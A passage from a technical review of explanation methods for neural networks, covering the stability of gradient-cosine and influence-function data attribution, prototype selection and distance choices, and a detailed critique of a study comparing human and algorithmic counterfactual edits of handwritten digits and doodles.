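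Grad-Cos looks stable by rank correlation, with values from 0.82 to 0.96, while influence functions stay below 0.07. It is less stable among the highest-scoring examples, which are the ones a user would see. When K and Søgaard compared the top tenth of training examples from each run, the Grad-Cos lists shared 35% to 72% of their examples. The overlap was lowest on the letters, between runs that differed only in their starting parameters.

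The label probably accounts for much of the overall correlation. Suppose two networks both rank the half of the training set with the query's label above the other half, but order the examples within each half at random. Their rank correlation would still be 0.75, and their top tenths would overlap by 20%. The correlations after a change of starting parameters, 0.87 on digits and 0.82 on letters, are only modestly above this baseline. Grad-Dot had a larger overlap than Grad-Cos in all six comparisons, perhaps because the same few examples have long gradients in every run.

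Whether this instability is a fault depends on what Grad-Cos is used for. Two networks that make the same predictions may have learned different things, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Raw-pixel cosine is perfectly stable because it does not use the network. But a researcher who uses Grad-Cos to compare two kinds of explanation wants a conclusion about the explanations, and a result from a single network may not hold after retraining.

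To make the scores more stable, K and Søgaard average them over many networks. When they compared two separate sets of 20 networks, the overlap for Grad-Cos rose from 62% to 89% on digits and from 35% to 62% on letters. The overlap for influence functions hardly improved. However, an averaged score describes what networks trained this way tend to do, and the user may want to know about the one network that made the prediction.

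K and Søgaard propose planting the cause of an error instead of using the tests from Hanawa and colleagues. They added a small mark to 100 training images of 0, relabelled them as 1s, and trained networks that then classified marked test images of 0 as 1s. A good method should give the marked training examples high scores for these errors. With averaging, every method did so on digits. On letters, they report in their results section that only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn, a method that adds up the effects of training steps, succeeded. In their introduction, however, they list Grad-Cos among the methods that failed on one of the datasets, so its performance on letters is unclear.

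*Make Every Example Count* (2023) provides partial evidence on stability. It examines self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's loss for that same example, which researchers use to find mislabelled data. When the starting parameters, data order and batch size were all changed together, the rank correlation between scores with TracIn was 0.94 on a question-answering dataset and 0.87 on a translation dataset. With an approximate influence function, it was 0.78 and 0.73. But self-influence gives each training example a single score, whereas explaining predictions requires a new ranking for every query. The result also doesn't apply to Grad-Cos, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every example would get the same score.

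Scores for large groups of examples may be steadier too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked the influence of whole domains of text as language models trained. That influence changed in broadly the same way across different starting parameters and data orders, except in one training run that went badly wrong. Data order seemed to matter slightly more than starting parameters, the reverse of what K and Søgaard found for Grad-Cos.

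### Gradient cosine in large language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so the text itself supplies the labels. Researchers compare these models' gradients to trace an output back to training texts or to select data for further training. *LESS* (2024), a selection method from Xia and colleagues, uses the cosine for the same reason Hanawa and colleagues do, to keep gradient lengths from distorting the choice.

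The early ranking does not hold in the most direct test so far. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a chosen property. One property was reflexive pronoun agreement, as in "The boy hurt himself", and another was a fact linking two names, such as a country and its capital. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained on the reduced text got wrong. The removed sentences were presumably why the full model got these queries right, so a good method should rank them near the top.

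They compared three methods, all using cosines of compressed gradients. One, the plain gradient cosine, is essentially Grad-Cos. The other two, K-FAC and TrackStar, first rescale the gradients using an approximation of the Hessian. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and the plain gradient cosine was consistently the weakest. In the class test of Hanawa and colleagues, however, Grad-Cos did better than the cosine version of the influence function, scoring 0.996 against 0.779.

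The evidence for the reversal comes from a single training run for each amount of data, using models that are small by current standards. None of the three methods performed strongly. On reflexive pronouns, at most 30% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property being tested, while BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 100%. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which sentences a method should find, and the class test has no comparable check.

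Sindlinger and colleagues also noticed a drawback of dividing by gradient length. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the texts that K-FAC ranked highest for factual queries were fragments without a verb, such as a place name followed by a date. They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name a lot of weight in a very short text. The cosine can apparently favour texts that contain little besides a name, whereas Grad-Dot favours examples with long gradients.

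Labels probably explain part of the weakness. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, wrote questions from five benchmarks, including trivia and school mathematics, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, one of four lettered options, or a structured record. They compared the questions' gradients in eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine of about 0.4 between gradients for questions from different benchmarks in the same answer format, and about 0 for questions from the same benchmark in different kinds of format.

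In this setting the answer is the label, so the result resembles the advantage Grad-Cos gives to images with the same label. Shared answer tokens don't fully explain the result, because lettered and numbered versions of multiple-choice questions also had similar gradients. Kim and colleagues found the same preference in data LESS selected. For a target benchmark with lettered answers, examples with lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the original pool. They acknowledge that training on examples in the right format often raises benchmark scores, but they object to treating a high cosine as evidence that two examples need the same knowledge or skill.

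The influence function is also sensitive to wording. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined the statement that the first President of the United States was George Washington. The most influential texts consistently gave the description before the name.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether gradient cosine could match a paraphrase to its original. They paraphrased 988 training examples, each a prompt with an answer, and looked for the original among five candidates with similar wording. Using the cosine of the full gradients in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, they found it 99.3% of the time. When they repeated the search with the model's own answers to the paraphrased prompts, accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

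Searching with the model's own answers is closer to how Grad-Cos explains a classifier's prediction, where the network's output also serves as the query's label. The low score suggests that the near-perfect result depended on the paraphrased answer staying close to the original. It is not necessarily an error, since the original example need not be the main influence on a newly written answer. Gradients from parts of the network did slightly better than the full gradient, averaging 25.6% for the best type of component.

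Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods included gradients scaled to unit length, hidden-layer activations, text embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. Agreement between these different kinds of method was low and varied with the task, though it was consistent across models. Researchers who replace gradient cosine with activation similarity should therefore expect different examples as explanations, and they cannot assume that a ranking of methods from one task will hold on another.

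Gradient cosine can still carry useful information about a large model. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) used it in *Grad Detect* to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They built three prototypes by separately averaging the gradients for questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. For a new question, they computed the cosine between its gradient and each prototype in every layer, then passed the results to a small trained classifier. Across 11 models, this separated correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and predicted whether the model would answer at all with 94% to 99% accuracy. Because the classifier learns to weight the layers, these figures do not show how well a single overall cosine would do.

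## How are prototypes chosen, and in which space is the distance to them measured?

Delaney and colleagues use real training images as prototypes and choose them with MMD-critic (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). Other methods would choose different prototypes for the same class, so a counterfactual close to one method's prototype may be far from another's.

### How MMD-critic chooses

MMD-critic looks for a small set of examples whose distribution resembles that of the whole class. It measures the mismatch by the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD². Let $Z$ be the set of prototypes and $X$ the set of class members. Let $\bar{k}(A,B)$ be the average of a function $k$, called the kernel, over every pair with one item from $A$ and one from $B$, including pairs of an item with itself. Then

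$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(Z,Z) - 2\,\bar{k}(Z,X) + \bar{k}(X,X)$$

The kernel turns a distance into a similarity, which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, so near-duplicates raise the mismatch. The middle term lowers the mismatch when the prototypes are similar to many class members. The last term involves only the class members, so it stays the same whichever prototypes the method picks.

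The search is greedy. It starts with an empty list, tries every class member, and keeps the one that gives the lowest MMD². It then repeats this with the earlier choices fixed, until the list is long enough.

Suppose a class has four members, at 0, 1, 2 and 6 on a line, and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two members. Members one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37, members two units apart have a similarity of 0.02, and the member at 6 has practically no similarity to the others.

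| Candidate | MMD² as first prototype | MMD² as second prototype, with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.476 | already chosen |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.248 |
| 6 | 0.844 | 0.160 |

The first prototype is 1, which has a neighbour on each side. The second is 6, the worst candidate in the first round, because it represents a point that 1 does not. Both 0 and 2 are more similar to the class as a whole, but they largely cover the same points as 1.

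The outlier's selection depends partly on the search order. The pair 0 and 2 would also have an MMD² of 0.160, although neither is near 6, but the greedy search cannot reach this pair after choosing 1. The selection also depends on the kernel's width. With $\exp(-0.01\,d^2)$, all four points count as similar, and the search mostly matches the class average of 2.25, so it picks 2 and then 1, leaving out 6.

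Delaney and colleagues give their kernel as $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2)$ and call it a standard radial basis function, although that function normally uses the squared distance. In the example, both forms give 1 and then 6 as prototypes when $\gamma$ is 1. The paper does not give their value of $\gamma$, which sets the kernel's width and could matter more than whether the distance is squared.

### How many prototypes, and nearest or average?

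A researcher who uses several prototypes has to combine the distances to them into one score. For example, three counterfactuals might lie at 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 on the same line.

| Counterfactual | Distance to 1 alone | Distance to nearer of 1 and 6 | Average distance to 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The counterfactual at 5.5 looks worst with one prototype, but ties for best with two if only the distance to the nearer prototype counts. The average distance to the two prototypes is the same for all three counterfactuals, even though 3.5 lies in a gap where the class has no members. This average also gives 6 as much weight as 1, although 1 represents three of the four points. Weighting the prototypes by the number of points they represent would make the averages 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

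Using the nearest prototype also has a drawback. Adding prototypes can reduce the distance to the nearest one but never increase it, so scores based on different numbers of prototypes are not comparable. Researchers at EPFL describe a similar problem when comparing whole networks, because people often compare many pairs of layers and report only the best match. The expected maximum rises with the number of comparisons even if the networks are unrelated. They address this by comparing the score with those obtained after shuffling the data. For prototypes, one could compare a counterfactual's best score with the best scores of unrelated images on the same prototypes.

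The choice affects Grad-Cos in the same way. In the earlier example with prototypes P and Q, the confident edit had a higher residual factor with P and the boundary edit had a higher one with Q. Both edits score 1.00 if the closest prototype counts and about 0.94 if the average counts. Delaney and colleagues report mean Grad-Cos scores for counterfactual-prototype pairs but do not state how many prototypes of each class they used for this comparison.

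### A prototype that depends on the query

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, use prototypes to steer the search for a counterfactual. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The compressing half is the encoder, ENC. For each class $i$ other than the query's, they find the $K$ members whose codes are closest to the query's code by L2 distance, and average those codes:

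$$\text{proto}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ENC}(x_k^i)$$

The search heads for the class $j$ whose prototype is nearest to the query $x_0$. Besides terms that favour a small change $\delta$ and, optionally, a new label, the quantity to be minimised includes

$$L_{\text{proto}} = \theta\,\|\text{ENC}(x_0+\delta)-\text{proto}_j\|_2^2$$

where $\theta$ here is a weight, not the network's parameters. Van Looveren and Klaise set $K$ to 5 for handwritten digits. They take class membership from the classifier's predictions, so a 5 that the classifier calls a 3 can contribute to a prototype of 3.

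MMD-critic gives a class one fixed set of prototypes, whereas this average changes with the query. Suppose the four points on the line were codes and $K$ were 2. A query at −1 would have a prototype at 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. A query at 5 would have a prototype at 4, the average of 2 and 6, even though the class has no members at 4.

Van Looveren and Klaise set $K$ to 2, 5, 20 and the size of the whole class. Their counterfactuals improved at first as $K$ grew, because the average included members further from the boundary with the query's class, but got worse when the average covered the whole class, which includes members close to other classes. Without an autoencoder, they use the $k$-th nearest member of the class in the original features as the prototype, so the same search can run without a latent space.

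### IM1 and reconstruction error

To judge the results, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced a score called IM1. They train one autoencoder only on the counterfactual class $i$ and another only on the query's original class $t_0$, and compare how well the two reconstruct the counterfactual $x_{\text{cf}}$:

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\|x_{\text{cf}}-AE_i(x_{\text{cf}})\|_2^2}{\|x_{\text{cf}}-AE_{t_0}(x_{\text{cf}})\|_2^2+\epsilon}$$

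The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A lower score is better because it means the autoencoder for the counterfactual class has a smaller error relative to the other autoencoder. In one of the paper's examples, a 5 barely altered to receive the label 3 scored 1.81. Another 5, changed more visibly into a 6, scored 1.04.

They generated 1,500 counterfactual digits with each of six versions of the search. Adding the prototype term to the basic version lowered the average IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16 and the average search time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds. Even the best version had an average IM1 of 1.10, which suggests its images often still resembled the original class at least as much as the new one.

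A ratio also hides the size of the errors. A counterfactual that both autoencoders reconstruct badly, with errors of 40 and 40, scores the same as one that both reconstruct well, with errors of 2 and 2. And because the calculation doesn't use the classifier, a low IM1 can be evidence that an image resembles its class, but not that the explanation is faithful.

### Learned prototypes and the effect of changing the distance

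ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, bases its predictions on learned prototypes of image parts, such as a bird's head. As *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes, convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of activation vectors. The network compares every vector with every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype. A final layer turns these matches into class scores. At the end of training, each prototype moves to the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so there is a real patch to show the user.

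The original similarity function takes the L2 distance $d$ between a patch and a prototype and computes

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The function gives very close matches far more weight when the network adds up its evidence, but it doesn't change which patch is closest. Because the network keeps only the best position, an image can match a prototype perfectly in one patch and look nothing like the prototype's source image elsewhere. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes other similarity functions, including Gaussian ones.

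Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026), changed only the distance, replacing L2-based similarity with cosine in ProtoPNet and four related architectures. They tuned each version and tested it on photographs of dog breeds and of 200 bird species. The paper's appendix covers three underlying networks, which makes 30 comparisons. Among the models with the best validation accuracy, cosine had the higher test accuracy in 29 of the 30. The table shows ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds, with the number of distinct prototypes in brackets.

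| Underlying network | L2 | L2 on vectors of length 1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% (1,983) | 77.8% (713) | 78.6% (1,062) |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% (1,682) | 85.8% (1,555) | 86.5% (829) |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% (2,134) | 67.3% (2,134) | 73.4% (809) |

Tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gap. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, compared the versions on six underlying networks, with the same computing budget for each version. Even with the first settings tried for them, cosine models beat the best L2 models on all six networks.

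The middle column shows that the choice of metric affects what the network learns as well as how distances are measured. For two vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance is $2-2\cos$, so L2 and cosine rank every pair in the same order. Yet with VGG-19, the two versions differ by six percentage points. The logarithm makes L2-based similarity respond differently to small and large distances, so training updates the network's parameters differently and produces a different arrangement of images in the latent space. Moffett and colleagues also found that the activations of L2 models varied mostly along a few directions, while those of cosine models were more spread out.

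When a researcher scores explanations for a finished network, the latent space is already fixed, so changing from L2 to cosine can alter the ranking only through the lengths of the vectors. The higher accuracy of cosine models shows that cosine is a good distance to train with, but it is weak evidence that cosine is better for comparing a human edit with a prototype in a network trained without it.

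Prototypes can also come from a network that is already trained. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, leave the encoder unchanged, group each class's activations with k-means, and use the average of each group as a prototype. They classify an image by its nearest prototype in L2 distance. On the line, k-means with two groups would give 1 and 6, the same prototypes as MMD-critic, but with one group it would give 2.25, which is not a member of the class.

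### Choosing in one space and measuring in another

The kernel that Delaney and colleagues give for MMD-critic takes images as its inputs, so they choose prototypes that are typical of their class by pixel distance. They then measure the counterfactuals' similarity to these prototypes with Grad-Cos, in the space of the classifier's gradients. Because small shifts in a digit's position inflate pixel distance, MMD-critic may choose two 5s of the same shape as separate prototypes, even though the network treats them almost alike.

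Separating the two steps has the advantage that the network supplying the score does not affect which images serve as the standard. But pixel distance captures the classes only roughly. Delaney and colleagues note that labeling each of 10,000 test digits by the nearest of 50 MMD-critic prototypes in pixel space is 75.57% accurate, compared with 98.93% for their convolutional network.

Distances in two latent spaces can disagree as well, even if the networks make identical predictions. Suppose a hidden layer has two units and a prototype's activations are (1, 1). One counterfactual has activations (3, 1), at a distance of 2, and another has (1, 2), at a distance of 1. If the second unit's activations become ten times as large and the weights leaving it a tenth as large, every prediction stays the same. But the prototype is now at (1, 10) and the counterfactuals are at (3, 10) and (1, 20),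 at distances of 2 and 10, so the first counterfactual is now closer. The same rescaling can also change Grad-Cos similarities, because it changes how much the weights on either side of the unit contribute to the gradient.

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* proves that, for any two label vectors in a softmax classifier, there is another model that assigns the same probabilities to every input but in which the cosine between those labels' vectors is 1 or −1. *ProtoPShare* (2020) gives examples from a trained model of part-prototype pairs that have similar meanings but are far apart in the representation space. These pairs are close under a similarity computed from the data.

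A counterfactual from the method of Van Looveren and Klaise may therefore score poorly on Grad-Cos even if the method works as designed. The method guides its search toward the average of five codes in an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images rather than classify them. Grad-Cos compares the result with different prototypes in a different network, and its score also depends on the labels. The method also returns the image that differs least from the query among those that receive a new label during the search, rather than the image closest to its own prototype.

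Scoring the method by distance to its own prototype in the autoencoder's space would be circular, because the method minimises that distance. The method would probably score better than one that only looks for small pixel changes, regardless of how people judge the images. IM1 is a more independent check because it uses separate autoencoders, but those were trained on the same kind of images with the same kind of reconstruction error.

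Van Looveren and Klaise also ran a test in a space that their prototype term does not use, made up of 256 activations from just before the classifier's output. They used MMD to compare each version's counterfactuals with real digits of the same class. For classes with more than 200 samples, the two versions without the prototype term mostly tested as worse than the best version. Aiming for a prototype in the autoencoder's space thus seems to have helped in the classifier's space too, at least for digits. Delaney and colleagues trained a classifier with the same architecture, but they scored the counterfactuals with gradients, where the benefit may not carry over.

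## What did the comparison of human and machine counterfactuals find?

When people correct a misclassified image by hand, they change much more of it than most counterfactual algorithms do, and the result looks more like a typical member of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues reported this in a 2022 preprint and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Their evidence about the size of the edits is strong, but their Grad-Cos evidence that the edited images are closer to class prototypes is weaker. This is because they averaged people's drawings before scoring them, and the network was much more confident about these averages than about the algorithms' images.

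### How the researchers collected the edits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Delaney and colleagues trained a convolutional network that misclassified 107 of the 10,000 test digits, and they picked 50 of these errors at random. They trained a second network of the same design on drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas from QuickDraw, Google's collection of doodles that people drew in 20 seconds each. Its accuracy was 97.02%, and they picked 30 of its 447 errors.

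Forty-two computer science students at University College Dublin edited all 50 digits. They drew on a canvas of 600 by 600 pixels, and the software shrank each finished drawing back to 28 by 28. Half of the students were told to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly, and the other half to make the smallest such changes. In a pilot, five more students edited the 30 doodles under the first instruction. The two studies produced 2,250 edits, 2,100 of them to digits.

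Each algorithm supplied only one image per error, so Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human edits of each error, pixel by pixel, into a single image for comparison. For the digits, this average apparently includes the edits of all 42 students, even those who were trying to change as little as possible. Apart from a comparison of the two instruction groups, the human scores are therefore for averaged images rather than any individual's edits.

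### How the algorithms search

Delaney and colleagues chose four often-cited algorithms that can handle images and have maintained public code: Min-Edit, CEM-PN, Revise, and the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise.

Min-Edit comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which describes the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters the input as little as possible while still changing the result. In the version that Delaney and colleagues give, the search minimises

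$$(b_t(I')-p_t)^2+\lambda\,\|I-I'\|_1$$

Here $b_t(I')$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class $t$ for the candidate image $I'$, and $p_t$ is the probability the researcher wants it to reach. The second term is the L1 distance from the query $I$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts.

Suppose $p_t$ is 1 and there are two candidate counterfactuals for the misread 5. A faintly altered image has a probability of 0.55 and an L1 distance of 4, while a fully redrawn 5 has a probability of 0.95 and a distance of 60. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the faint alteration has the lower loss (0.24 versus 0.60). With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the redrawn 5 does (0.06 versus 0.21). Min-Edit's preference for tiny changes therefore depends partly on the value of $\lambda$. According to the 2017 paper, several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one.

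Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, designed CEM-PN to find what they call pertinent negatives, features whose absence is necessary for the current prediction. In one of their examples, the classifier labels a digit a 3 partly because it has no short horizontal line at the top, which would make it a 5. The search looks for an addition $\delta$ to the query $x_0$ that minimises

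$$c\,f(\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-AE(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The two middle terms keep the addition small. The last term is the error that an autoencoder makes in reconstructing the new image, and it discourages images unlike the training data. The first term pushes the classifier away from its original prediction $t_0$:

$$f(\delta)=\max\Big\{\text{Pred}_{t_0}(x_0+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t_0}\text{Pred}_i(x_0+\delta),\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

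The term falls as the strongest other class overtakes $t_0$, and stops falling once that class leads by $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0, moving past the decision boundary does not lower the term further.

Two features of this design put CEM-PN at a disadvantage in the comparison. The formula doesn't specify a target class, so a 5 misread as a 3 could end up as an 8. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) also notes that a person could turn a 9 into a 4 by erasing the top, which CEM-PN cannot do in its original form because it only adds pixels. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because the participants could also erase but added pixels more often than they removed them.

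Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, developed Revise to suggest realistic changes to people who had received an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refusal of credit. Revise uses a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new images. If $G$ is the part that turns codes into images, the search looks for a code $z'$ that minimises

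$$\ell(b(G(z')),t)+\lambda\,\|G(z')-I\|_1$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the target class $t$. The search starts from the query's code, takes small steps to reduce the total, and stops when the classifier's label changes to the target. Because $G$ produces the whole image, Revise can alter every pixel, including those unrelated to the error.

The quality of Revise's counterfactuals depends heavily on the autoencoder. In a test from *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, Revise turned a 9 into a convincing 4 with a strong autoencoder, but failed to produce a valid counterfactual with a weak one. *Clarity* (2022) found Revise's images generally better and less noisy than those from searches that change pixels directly, though some were still unrealistic. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier failure rate of 22% on MNIST, and in their own study Revise found no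 counterfactual for many of the doodles.

### People made much larger changes

On the digits, the human averages were significantly further from the query than the images from Min-Edit, CEM-PN and the prototype-guided search, by both L1 and L2 distance. Revise's images, however, were further from the query than the human averages by L1, and not reliably different by L2. One would expect this from a method that redraws the whole image, because many slight changes add up in L1 but contribute little to L2. The doodles showed essentially the same pattern.

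The reported test statistics are a little doubtful. For the digits, the analysis of variance has 4 and 45 degrees of freedom, which would fit 50 images in total, but five sets of 50 images would normally give 4 and 245. Still, the differences are so large, with F values above 300, that a corrected analysis would be very unlikely to reverse the result.

Averaging the drawings probably made people's changes look smaller than they were. Suppose ten people each add a stroke of ten pixels in a different place. Each drawing is 10 from the query in L1 distance and about 3.2 in L2 distance. Their average has 100 pixels that each change by a tenth, so its L1 distance is still 10, but its L2 distance is only 1. The average drawing can never be further from the query than the individual drawings are on average. Scoring the drawings one by one would therefore leave the gap between people and the three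 closer methods at least as large, and might put people further from the query than Revise in L2 distance.

Students told to make the smallest possible changes did make smaller ones, but their changes were still significantly larger than the algorithms'. Delaney and colleagues say this about the algorithms in general, though it presumably excludes Revise, which already had larger L1 distances than people.

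Some of the remaining gap may come from a difference in feedback. An algorithm checks the classifier after every step and can stop as soon as the label changes. In the procedure Delaney and colleagues describe, participants got no such feedback, so even someone who wanted to make the smallest change had to guess how much would be enough, and drawing a clear 5 was a sensible way to be safe. Showing the classifier's current label beside the canvas would reveal how small people's edits become when they know where the boundary is.

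The drawing tool may also have added some distance. Enlarging an image to 600 by 600 pixels and shrinking it again can blur strokes that nobody edited. Researchers could measure this by resizing unedited digits the same way. The effect is probably small compared with a redrawn stroke, but it could still matter in a comparison with Min-Edit, whose changes are also small.

### Confidence, density and substitutability

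Delaney and colleagues then checked how well each image represented the counterfactual class. For two of the scores, they used Monte Carlo dropout (MC-Dropout). Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. MC-Dropout keeps it on after training and passes the same image through the network many times, so the prediction varies. MC-Mean and MC-Std are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted probability across these passes.

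For example, if five passes give the class 5 probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, MC-Mean is 0.60 and MC-Std is 0.29. The preprint's appendix splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\mathbb{V}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{V}\big(\mathbb{E}(y\mid x,\Theta)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{V}(y\mid x,\Theta)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the network that remains after each random selection. If $y$ is 1 when the image is a 5 and 0 otherwise, the first part is the variance between passes, which is 0.084 in the example. The second is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the passes, which is 0.156, and it is large when individual passes are close to even. The total is 0.24. MC-Std reflects only the first part, so MC-Mean is the better guide to whether an image lies near the decision boundary.

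The table gives these scores and three others, with results for digits before the slash and results for doodles after it. Higher is better for MC-Mean, 10-LOF and substitutability, and lower is better for MC-Std and for IM1, the ratio of two autoencoders' reconstruction errors.

| Measure | People (averaged) | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | Van Looveren and Klaise | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Mean | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
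| MC-Std | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
| IM1 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
| 10-LOF | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Substitutability | 50.05 / 55.98 | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 |

People have the highest MC-Mean by a wide margin on both datasets, which shows that they aim well inside the class. Lower scores are unsurprising for methods that stop near the boundary. A researcher could increase these methods' confidence by raising $p_t$ in Min-Edit or $\kappa$ in CEM-PN, so the result doesn't show that the algorithms are unable to produce counterfactuals well inside the class.

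Some of the algorithms' images probably did not reach the counterfactual class. There are five kinds of doodle, so the winning class always has a probability of at least 0.20. Revise averages 0.16, so another class must have won for at least one in six of its images while dropout was on. The true share is probably much higher, since the winning class for a misread doodle will often need a probability nearer 0.5. CEM-PN averages 0.19, so it must have had some failures too. Revise's figure is puzzling because its doodle results are supposed to cover only cases where it found a counterfactual. Those images may have crossed the boundary in an ordinary pass but fallen back when dropout switched units off.

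The doodle results also show why MC-Std is hard to interpret by itself. Revise has the best MC-Std, 0.03, but the lowest MC-Mean. For Revise's images, the network gives the counterfactual class a low probability that barely varies between passes.

Substitutability measures whether the counterfactuals could replace real training images. Delaney and colleagues used each source's images, labelled with their intended classes, as the only training data for a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier finds the training images closest to a new image by pixel distance, then assigns the label of the closest one or the label chosen by a vote among the few closest. They divided its accuracy on the real test set by the accuracy of a similar classifier that used prototypes from MMD-critic. For the digits, the 50 prototypes gave an accuracy of 75.57%, so a substitutability score of 50 means an accuracy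 of about 38%.

People's edits score highest on both datasets, but only narrowly on the digits. Their lead of 0.8 points over the prototype-guided search corresponds to about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, or some 60 of the 10,000 test digits. Delaney and colleagues don't report a score for the unedited digits, but it is probably close to Min-Edit's 42.72, because Min-Edit's images differ so little from the originals. If so, people's edits added about seven points. Their lead is clearer on the doodles, at 6.6 points, though it comes from only 30 images and five participants.

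Averaging may explain the narrow lead. A single drawing has quirks that put it further from other drawings of the same class, and an average has fewer of them. If the drawings varied independently around the class average, a new drawing's expected squared distance would be $2\sigma^2$ from a single drawing but only about $1.02\,\sigma^2$ from the average of 42, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the class. Edits of the same misread 5 vary less than independently drawn 5s, so the real benefit is smaller, but even a small benefit could add 0.6 percentage points. Computing one score per student from their 50 edits would remove the benefit, and the spread of the 42 scores would show whether 0.8 points is meaningful.

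Human counterfactuals do not score best on the local outlier factor, or 10-LOF. This measure roughly compares how close an image is to its ten nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours are to their own. If an image is on average 4 units from its neighbours and they are 2 units from theirs, it sits in a sparse region and is probably an outlier. Delaney and colleagues use a version centred on zero, in which higher values mean that an image fits better among the data.

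Revise scores 0.32 on the digits, while people score only 0.06. The prototype-guided search also scores slightly better than people on both datasets. People do score better than Min-Edit, as Delaney and colleagues emphasise, but these results don't support the claim that human edits are the most representative. Revise may do so well because autoencoders tend to produce smooth, ordinary-looking images. However, Delaney and colleagues describe the measure as comparing an image with the data in general, so an image between a 3 and a 5 could score well without being a good example of either. The low MC-Mean of Revise suggests that this happened.

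IM1 hardly separates the methods. On the digits, people have the best score, 0.98, and the worst score is 1.04. On the doodles, Revise scores slightly better than people. The table has no standard errors, so these differences could easily be noise.

### The Grad-Cos result

The final comparison used Grad-Cos to measure how similar the human averages and the algorithms' images were to the MMD-critic prototypes. On both datasets, the human averages had the highest mean similarity.

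Delaney and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people add meaningful features guided by their idea of a typical class member. The drawings fit that interpretation. When a helicopter was misread as a mushroom, participants added rotor blades. Revise found no counterfactual for that image, and the other algorithms made changes too faint to see. When an unfinished pizza was misread as a mushroom, participants filled in what was missing.

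Grad-Cos does not detect rotor blades directly, and the preprint shows its results only as bars with standard errors. The preprint includes significance tests for distance but not for Grad-Cos. Because every method worked on the same errors, a paired test could compare the scores error by error and show whether the human lead is consistent or comes from a few images.

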